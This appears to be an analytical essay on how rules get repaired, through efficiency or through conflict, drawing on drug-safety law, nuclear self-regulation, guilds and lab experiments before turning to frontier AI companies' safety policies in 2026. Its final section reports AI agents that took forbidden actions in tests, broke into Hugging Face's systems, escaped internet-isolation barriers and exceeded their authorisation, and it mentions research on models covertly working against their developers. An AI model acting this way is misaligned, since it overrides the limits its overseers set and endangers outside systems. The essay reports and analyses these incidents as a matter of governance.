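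A simplified dispute over audits shows which events would be more informative. Suppose an audit rule would be worth 3 to a cloud company, cost a developer 6, and cost 4 to negotiate. People initially think audits are worth 4 to the public, so the joint gain is 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, less than the cost of negotiating. The public pays little attention, so it applies pressure equal to only a twentieth of its stake, or 0.2. Adding the cloud company's 3 brings the pressure for the rule to 3.2, against the developer's 6. Neither mechanism produces a rule.

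Now suppose new evidence can raise the value of audits to the public to 12, and an outcry can raise the public's pressure to four-fifths of its stake.

| **What happens** | **Joint gain (must exceed 4)** | **Pressure for the rule (must exceed 6)** | **Mechanism that predicts a rule** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3.2 | neither |
| Experts find a defect and the public does not notice | 9 | 3.6 | efficiency |
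| An outcry without new evidence about audits | 1 | 6.2 | conflict |
| A public failure that reveals a defect | 9 | 12.6 | both |

The most dramatic event is the least useful for telling the mechanisms apart. A rule change after a defect that only experts noticed would be better evidence of repair, and a change after an outcry or election that revealed nothing new would be better evidence of conflict. Looking at failures that did not lead to reform also helps, since a list of successful reforms leaves them out.

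Probability theory gives a way to weigh the evidence. If the two mechanisms are the only candidates, then after an observation E

odds of efficiency = earlier odds × P(E | efficiency) / P(E | conflict)

where P(E | efficiency) is the probability of seeing E if the efficiency mechanism was at work. Suppose that reform after a public failure has a probability of 0.6 under efficiency and 0.5 under conflict. Someone who starts with even odds should then put the probability of efficiency at only about 55 percent. If the winners also compensated the losers, and this is five times as likely under efficiency, the probability rises to about 86 percent.

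Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent once we know the mechanism. The trigger and the timing often rest on the same facts, so counting both in full would make us too confident.

The two mechanisms can also work together. Aydinonat and Ylikoski note that Knight's theory is best at explaining why an institution has its particular rules, while theories based on coordination tend to explain why the institution exists at all. For example, a failure might explain why a legislature passed an audit law, and developers' bargaining power might explain why the law lets auditors see only a model's answers. The law's date would help test the first explanation, and early drafts and amendments would help show whether the developers got the terms they wanted.

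## Evidence from older institutions and from experiments

Twice in the twentieth century, the US Congress was already considering a drug reform bill when a medicine caused a disaster. Comparing each bill with the law that followed helps show what the disaster changed.

### Two drug disasters and two laws

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could act against adulterated or falsely labelled medicines, but companies did not have to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by the 1930s the Act was widely considered obsolete, and people disagreed bitterly about what should replace it. By 1937 they had settled most of these disagreements, but the bill to replace the Act had stalled in Congress.

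That autumn the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had tested the product's flavour but not its toxicity. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. Officials could seize the stock only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If the company had called it a "solution", officials would have had no legal grounds to act.

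Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. A manufacturer now had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could normally sell it if the agency did not object within 60 days.

*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) describes the law as a reaction to the deaths, while Ballentine writes only that they hastened it. Each description fits a different part of the Act. Earlier versions of the bill had not required safety evidence before sale, so that requirement, which would have exposed the poison, was probably a response to the deaths. But the Act also covered cosmetics and medical devices, which reformers had wanted to regulate for years.

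The same party held the presidency and both houses of Congress before and after the deaths, which favours the efficiency mechanism. But public pressure increased. The advocacy group ACSH describes how mothers of young victims wrote to President Roosevelt and women's organisations rallied for the strongest possible law. The law has since outlasted many changes of government. The safety clause looks like a repair overall, while the timing fits both mechanisms.

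The 1962 reform looks less like a repair. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices since 1959, and his bill would have limited drug patents and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. By June 1962 his opponents in the Senate had weakened it considerably. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. By October both houses had unanimously passed a stronger bill.

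The law's best-known clause required proof that a drug was effective. This would not have prevented the thalidomide disaster, because the drug did work as a sedative. The problem was its safety, which the 1938 Act already covered, and Kelsey had used that Act to block the drug. Other clauses addressed the failure more directly. Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete, or the drug would have gone on sale automatically. Under the new law, the FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold. The manufacturer had also supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, many of whose patients didn't know it was experimental. The new law generally required patients' consent to experimental drugs.

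The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that FDA officials were already considering effectiveness in the 1950s, so Congress partly wrote existing practice into law. Kefauver's patent limits did not survive, so the drug companies lost on testing but kept the patents that supported their prices. Thalidomide explains why the bill passed in 1962, but many of its terms came from an older dispute.

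Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, write that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In both of these cases reformers had a bill ready, so we can't tell how Congress would have responded to the disasters without one.

### Why nuclear operators inspected each other

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the operators in Pennsylvania had not learned of it. In December 1979, though no law required it, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants and share reports of incidents. The publisher's summary of Rees's *Hostages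 of Each Other* describes an extraordinary transformation of safety standards and a surprising success for self-regulation.

The operators had an unusual reason to care about one another's plants, because the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires them all to contribute to compensation if one has a serious accident. Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the government's nuclear regulator, argues that this made the operators each other's insurers.

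Suppose 70 operators would each pay 10 towards the damage from an accident at any plant, or 700 in total. If carelessness at one plant raises the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, the expected damage rises by 7. The careless operator's expected payment through the fund rises by only 0.1, while the other 69 operators' payments rise by a combined 6.9. Sharing the damage therefore gives operators a strong reason to inspect each other's plants, but little extra reason to be careful at their own.

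Inspections also need consequences. Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. Ellis had an obvious interest in praising INPO, but Wolak and Taylor, who compare risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, also credit it with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives.

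Pressure from other operators was not always enough. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning report on its senior management, and its top executives left in 1988. The government's power to close a plant thus made INPO's sanctions more credible.

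INPO does well on the tests for the efficiency mechanism. It was created soon after a failure, it addressed the poor information sharing behind that failure, and every operator joined. It has also survived many changes of government.

But the industry had been losing power before the accident. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the dismantling of the political environment that had favoured nuclear companies after 1954. In 1974, Congress split up the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to identify faults in particular plants. The operators may therefore have founded INPO partly to avoid stricter regulation.

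INPO's secrecy is some evidence against this being the main reason, because its confidential grades are a poor way to impress Congress. Confidentiality may encourage operators to be honest with inspectors, but it also makes it hard for the public to check the inspectors' work.

### Guilds and the people outside them

INPO's members tried to prevent accidents that would have harmed both them and the public. But an association can also serve its members at the public's expense, and historians disagree about whether European guilds mostly did this or benefited the public too.

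In 1994, the economists Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published an influential explanation of merchant guilds based on efficiency. Medieval rulers earned tolls from foreign merchants but had a commitment problem, because they could also seize the merchants' goods, and merchants who feared this would stay away.

Suppose 100 merchants visit a port and bring its ruler 100 a year in total. He could seize goods worth 3 from any of them. The port is crowded, so if one merchant stops coming, the others take over most of his business and the ruler loses only 0.5 a year. With a discount factor of 0.8, losing 1 a year from next year onwards costs him 4 today. If he robs one merchant and only that merchant stays away, he gains 3 and loses 2. If all 100 stay away, he loses 400, which is more than the 300 he would get by robbing everyone.

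The merchants are therefore safe only if they can boycott the port together. But each merchant is tempted to break the boycott, since the first to return would have no competitors. A guild could punish members who broke it. The Hansa, a league of mostly German trading towns, embargoed Flanders in 1358, and its merchants returned in 1360 with wider privileges.

*The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) examines how guilds affected commercial security, product quality, training and innovation, among other things. Ogilvie argues that guilds' behaviour makes most sense as an attempt to secure rents, meaning income above what members could have earned in open competition. Guilds shared these rents with rulers, who in return granted and enforced the guilds' privileges. She concedes that guilds sometimes did things that may have helped the economy grow.

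In a passage from her 2019 book, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), Sheilagh Ogilvie writes that guilds mostly enriched their members at the expense of consumers and outsiders, and protected those members from innovators. *A review essay on The European Guilds* finds that the book's wealth of evidence supports this view of craft guilds.

Both accounts could be right about the same guild, because a guild that can stop its members from trading with Flanders can probably also stop outsiders from trading at home. Merchants might organise for protection and later use the same power to keep out rivals. However, Ogilvie and Jeremy Edwards have pointed out that the medieval fairs of Champagne protected merchants whether or not they belonged to a guild, so guilds were not the only way to make trade safe.

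France provides an unusually clear test of why craft guilds lasted. In early 1776 the reforming minister Turgot abolished most of them. He lost office in May, and by August the crown had brought them back in modified form. Revolutionaries abolished them for good in 1791. The guilds' value for training and quality can hardly have changed in those few months of 1776, but control of the government did. This is strong evidence that guilds depended on political power by then, although we can learn little from it about why people founded them centuries earlier.

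### Changing sides on a Sunday morning

Swedes used to drive on the left, while their neighbours drove on the right. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. But about 83 percent of voters rejected a switch in a consultative referendum in 1955. Parliament approved the switch in 1963, and shortly before 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, all traffic stopped, moved to the other side of the road and waited until 5 to continue.

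The Swedish case favours the efficiency mechanism, although the government overrode public opinion, which might suggest conflict. The Social Democrats led the government throughout this period, so no new party had come to power. The growing number of cars was making the mismatch with neighbouring countries a bigger problem and would also have made a later switch more expensive. Swedish drivers as a group also had no lasting stake in driving on the left, unlike guild members, who made money from their privileges.

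The referendum measured which side people wanted to drive on, but drivers choose a side based on what they expect others to do. On the morning of the switch, a driver only needed to think it more likely than not that oncoming cars would keep right. A long publicity campaign and an exact changeover time made that easy to believe. The switch shows that a decree can move an equilibrium with little resistance. The gain in safety may have been small, however. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, but returned to about their previous level within two years.

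### An experiment on choosing sanctions

It is hard to rule out shifts of power in historical cases, whereas experimenters can give all participants the same power. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose an institution with sanctions if they were free to leave it. They had 84 participants in seven groups of 12, who played for 30 rounds. In each round, participants first chose whether to join a community with sanctions or one without. They then received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute to a common project. If c<sub>i</sub> is a participant's contribution and n is the number of people in the chosen community, the participant's payoff is

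20 − c<sub>i</sub> + (1.6 / n) × (the community's total contributions).

In a community of 12, a participant gets back about 0.13 of each token they contribute. If everyone contributes all 20 of their tokens, each earns 32, but a participant who contributes nothing while the others contribute all of theirs earns 49.3.

Everybody then received another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning community, members could spend each of these tokens either to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one. A free rider in the example gains 17.3 tokens, so six punishment tokens, which take away 18, are enough to make free riding unprofitable.

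In the first round, 37 percent of participants chose the sanctioning community, and 93 percent did in the last. Members of that community earned less during the first few rounds because they were paying to punish each other. Their contributions then rose, and they earned more than people in the other community. Participants could see the average results of both communities, so this was a small-scale version of the competition and copying that Alchian described for firms. Nobody needed to negotiate, and no powerful group could block the change.

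*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants at seven European labs. The table shows the last round of the original experiment and of four of the repetitions.

| | **Chose sanctions** | **Average contribution with sanctions** | **Average earnings with sanctions** | **Average earnings without** |
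|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five labs met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not, although their results still leaned towards sanctions. The researchers had also planned to use labs in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi but dropped them because of the pandemic, so they caution against generalising to other cultures. They also note that sanctions might lose their advantage if imposing them cost more.

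*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports widespread punishment of people who cooperated in experiments with 16 groups of participants from different societies. If such punishment is common enough, sanctions can discourage the cooperation they are meant to protect.

Researchers have run similar games with AI language models as players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), some models almost unanimously joined the sanctioning community, while others left it as they contributed less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that costly sanctions did not increase cooperation among models of any size tested, and that the models punished the wrong players. Whether the sanction was called a "fee" or a "punishment" did not explain the result. Simulations with language models are therefore a poor guide to how people would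 respond to a new sanction.

### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

Participants in the sanctions experiment could join a better arrangement whenever they liked, but people who want to change a convention have to persuade others to change too. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied how large a determined minority has to be to persuade the rest.

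The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner, and each suggested a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to always use a different name.

The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 percent. When the minority was below 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. When it was 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of them were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

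A minority can succeed for the same reason chance departures can in Young's model. People respond to a few recent meetings, so each switch encourages others. Suppose each person uses the name that most of their last 12 partners used. If 15 percent of people always use the new name, the chance that at least seven of a person's last 12 partners used it is about one in 1,500. If 25 percent do, the chance is about one in 70.

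The researchers stress that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. A review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), reports estimates from 3.5 to 40 percent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the typical range at 20 to 30 percent but notes that the threshold depends on memory and on who meets whom. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that the threshold among language models depends on the convention. One population abandoned a name it was biased against even though it had no committed minority.

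In Centola's experiment the new name was no better than the old one, so a convention can change without making the group better off. The researchers suggest that governments could change conventions in online communities by placing paid commenters there.

Participants in this experiment also had little reason to feel attached to a name. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues tested what happens when people do feel attached, in an experiment around the 2020 US elections reported in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*. After each group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs for half of its members to favour the other. Groups with neutral labels switched quickly, but groups with partisan political images as labels remained stuck in costly disagreement, even though the payoffs were the same. In another experiment, with 1,400 participants and described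 in a University of Lausanne seminar abstract, differences in what people wanted sometimes dramatically limited the effect of small interventions.

### When groups keep a harmful norm

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members all eventually wanted to change their norm. The experiments involved 1,020 students in 54 groups, usually of 20. In each round, participants met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. The payoffs then changed for one participant after another, until everyone earned more from green. But partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was higher for a participant whose colour few others had chosen.

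Let b be the extra earnings from green, p the maximum penalty and q the share of people who choose green. Suppose the penalty for a mismatch is proportional to the share of people who choose the other colour. Someone who chooses green then meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and pays p(1 − q), so the expected penalty is p(1 − q)². The expected penalty for choosing blue is pq². Green is at least as good when

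b ≥ p(1 − q)² − pq² = p(1 − 2q), or q ≥ ½ − b / 2p.

If b is 14 percent of p, 43 percent of the group must choose green before everyone else would benefit from doing the same. Some people may switch earlier because they hope to speed up the change. The researchers predicted that groups would change if this threshold was below 35 percent and would usually stay with blue if the threshold was well above 35 percent.

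| **Condition** | **Threshold** | **Groups that changed** |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
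| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model's 96 percent success rate covers the 24 groups in the first four rows. In the other 30 groups, the threshold was the same as in the baseline, but 16 changed. This suggests that expectations can matter as much as payoffs. A poll was particularly effective because people learned that most others also wanted to change. Faster feedback did little, and may have discouraged people by quickly showing them that most of the group still chose blue.

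When participants could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, although a lower penalty would have made it easier to abandon a norm that was harming them. They seem to have wanted to avoid the costs of the transition, and those who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to raise it. So even people with similar interests may not repair their own rules. Most of those who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

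### Which conditions favour repair

Free exit helps the efficiency mechanism, because people can leave a bad rule without winning a vote. The mechanism had another advantage in the sanctions experiment, where outsiders could not free ride on a community's contributions. By contrast, much of the benefit of an AI developer's precautions goes to people who are not its customers.

A visible failure can help either mechanism. In 1962, one such failure helped pass parts of Kefauver's older bill as well as clauses that addressed the failure itself. The poll experiment suggests the public also needs to see that others want the change. Developers may not act on a defect even if every one of them privately recognises it.

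Having few parties makes agreement easier, whether or not the agreement is good for everyone else. Nuclear operators cooperated to prevent accidents, while guilds and rulers cooperated to share the gains from excluding competitors. The effect on everyone else depends on whether the people who would be harmed can influence the agreement. The nuclear industry's compensation fund made operators bear some of the cost of an accident, but consumers had no similar influence over guilds.

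Credible sanctions can sustain a repair, as at Peach Bottom, or protect a privilege, as with guilds. A company's concern for its reputation is often a weak substitute for them. A 1977 article on the Cato Institute's website reported that drug companies generally made broader claims and gave less information about hazards in Latin America than in the United States, where promotional material had to meet FDA standards. The companies presumably cared about their reputation in both places, but American regulators could punish them.

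Experiments leave out several things that matter in politics. Participants in the blue and green experiment earned $36.10 on average, including $10 for attending, and sessions lasted less than 75 minutes. Larger stakes could make people more careful, but they would also give people reason to hire lobbyists or challenge a rule in court. In the laboratory, software carries out every penalty, and participants cannot avoid one through bribery. The experiments show that people can often reach a better arrangement when nobody has the power to stop them, but they do not show how often this is true outside the laboratory.

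Some experiments do include inequality. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes one by Tavoni and colleagues, in which groups of six had to contribute enough to avoid a simulated climate disaster. For the first three rounds, software made three poor players contribute the maximum and three rich players contribute nothing. Once players could choose, the rich continued to contribute much less. In another version, players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to contribute, which made groups much more likely to avoid the disaster.

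## Whether AI companies can repair their own safety rules

An AI developer can revise its safety framework easily and without anyone else's consent, so if people repair failing rules anywhere in frontier AI oversight, we would expect them to do it here. But a developer chooses its rules while racing rivals to build the same kind of model. It may know what is wrong with its rules and still believe that fixing them alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

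### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the original commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

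In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. Anthropic put those plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates, and committed to publishing Risk Reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

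Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

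Critics thought the company had given up the part of the policy that mattered. The newsletter Transformer titled its analysis *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

The change looks like the efficiency mechanism from inside the company, because stronger competition had made an old rule more burdensome. But the joint gain has to be counted across everyone the rule affects, and the public had no part in the decision. The public lost little if Anthropic is right that a lone pause would achieve little, but it may have lost a good deal if the pledge had been putting pressure on other developers to be careful. As far as outsiders know, the pledge had never forced a long pause, so its removal does not show whether Anthropic would have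 kept it.

Anthropic has kept revising its safety policy. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest edition. Anthropic had by then revised the policy four times in under five months, compared with three times in the policy's first twenty months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Frequent revision lets a company respond to what it learns, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know which standard a model had to meet.

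The roadmap has similar strengths and weaknesses. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. That is progress on a specific problem, but the company both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

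OpenAI made its rules depend on rivals ten months before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks dangerous capabilities and sorts the most serious into "High" and "Critical". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

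A rule that depends on what rivals do can help careful developers trust each other, if each promises to be strict as long as the others are. OpenAI's clause describes when the company might lower its requirements but includes no promise to raise them when others do. One reckless developer could therefore lead several careful ones to loosen their rules. Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. A company with a long lead can pause without losing it, but companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, and that is when the condition leaves Anthropic free to continue.

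### What changed after the July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, though nobody had asked them to. Other companies then reported cases of their own. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* lists four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) whose models took unplanned or forbidden actions during tests. Some models reached the internet and intruded on websites, so far without significant consequences.

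The incidents revealed a defect in the rules. Companies had concentrated on what models might do after release, and had relied heavily on isolated test environments to contain them before then. Both developers responded quickly. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

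OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to Astra, a model approaching the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also reported that new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework.

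On 20 September a model in training got past barriers meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

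The written rules followed more slowly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines were provisional, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases as part of the company's process, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public. OpenAI now also trains frontier models without live internet access. But it does not seem to have published the full rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

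Anthropic went further at the end of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model can help with research on its successors.

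The table separates standing rules from decisions that applied to one occasion.

| **Response in 2026** | **What kind of change was it?** |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses in August and September | Single decisions |
| Anthropic's summer pause in riskier training | Single decision |
| OpenAI's holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra | Single decision |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and pause in releases | Single decisions, which it can extend |
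| OpenAI's ban on live internet access in frontier training | Published practice |
| OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews | Published procedure, with the full framework unfinished |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Standing rule, which it hopes to formalise |
| Access for outside evaluators | Public pledges, followed by agreements with evaluators |

The most costly measures are nearly all one-time decisions rather than lasting rules. This may be because a company can stop a training run in a day but needs months to write a good rule. Engineers can also repair the defect during a pause, and there may then be no reason to make the pause permanent. Still, a one-time decision gives rivals and the public little evidence of what the company will do next time.

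Anthropic's case is the more surprising, because it removed a promise to pause in February but had paused repeatedly by November. On the rules account, its oversight weakened over the year, but on the equilibrium account it may have strengthened, if Anthropic's staff and rivals now expect it to stop after a serious incident. To find out, we would need to see what Anthropic does the next time it has a lot to lose by stopping.

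The responses do well on two of the tests for the efficiency mechanism. They came soon after a failure, and the bans on internet access and the extra monitoring address that failure directly. But the failure also exposed the companies to outside pressure. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 loss-of-control incidents. The companies may have been repairing their rules, protecting themselves from lawsuits and new laws, or both.

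### Letting outsiders in

Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to admitting them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to match the commitment.

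By late November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors would receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved copies of models at different stages. METR will study monitoring and alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI said the work also supports its obligations under the White House accord, so the repair was not purely voluntary.

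The agreements change the rules more than a pause does. Once outsiders have seen how a company works, ending their access would attract attention and might suggest that the company had something to hide. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Some of the evaluators' work is also closer to consulting than to inspection. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

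AI developers have less reason to make inspection work than the nuclear operators in INPO did, because they don't have to help pay for each other's accidents. An accident at one developer might damage public trust in all of them, but that developer's customers might also move to its rivals.

### Is the race an assurance game?

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which suggests they did not expect their employers to solve the problem separately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that the industry might soon have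 to slow down but that no company could do so alone.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies in democratic countries would first admit evaluators, then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's own delay of a model and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

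Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A leading company may well benefit from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind. His doubt matters more for any agreed limit on the pace of development than for the evaluators, whom Anthropic admitted without waiting for others.

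No agreement on pace seems to have followed by early December. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay proposing legislation, and within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards.

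A company that is confident its rivals are careful will stay careful in an assurance game but take advantage of them in a prisoner's dilemma. We could tell the two games apart by seeing which a company does, but no developer has yet had good reason for such confidence, so the evidence is indirect.

Statements of willingness do not help much, because companies in either game would prefer general caution to a general race. The legal site Lawfare discusses a developer's offer to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably do the same. A company that hoped to cheat could make the same offer, but verification would let the others resume at once if it did cheat.

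The pauses are harder to explain, because being careful alone is the worst outcome in both games, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without a commitment from anyone else. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented its pause as a choice made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The simplest explanation is that an incident changes a company's own payoffs for a while. After a breach, carrying on as before could lead to a lawsuit, another breach or the loss of worried staff, so a short pause may be worthwhile whatever rivals do.

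The cost of pausing may also be lower than companies fear. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day it announced its delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and the previous week had been volatile, but investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a disaster. The article also reports that both companies kept releasing frontier models while promising to pace themselves. Anthropic had released two earlier that month.

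Amodei gives another reason why strictness might benefit a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If better recruitment raised a developer's payoff from being strict alone from 0 to 1 in the earlier assurance game, the confidence it needed that its rival would also be strict would fall from two-thirds to one-half. However, this is Amodei's own account, and thezvi points out that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

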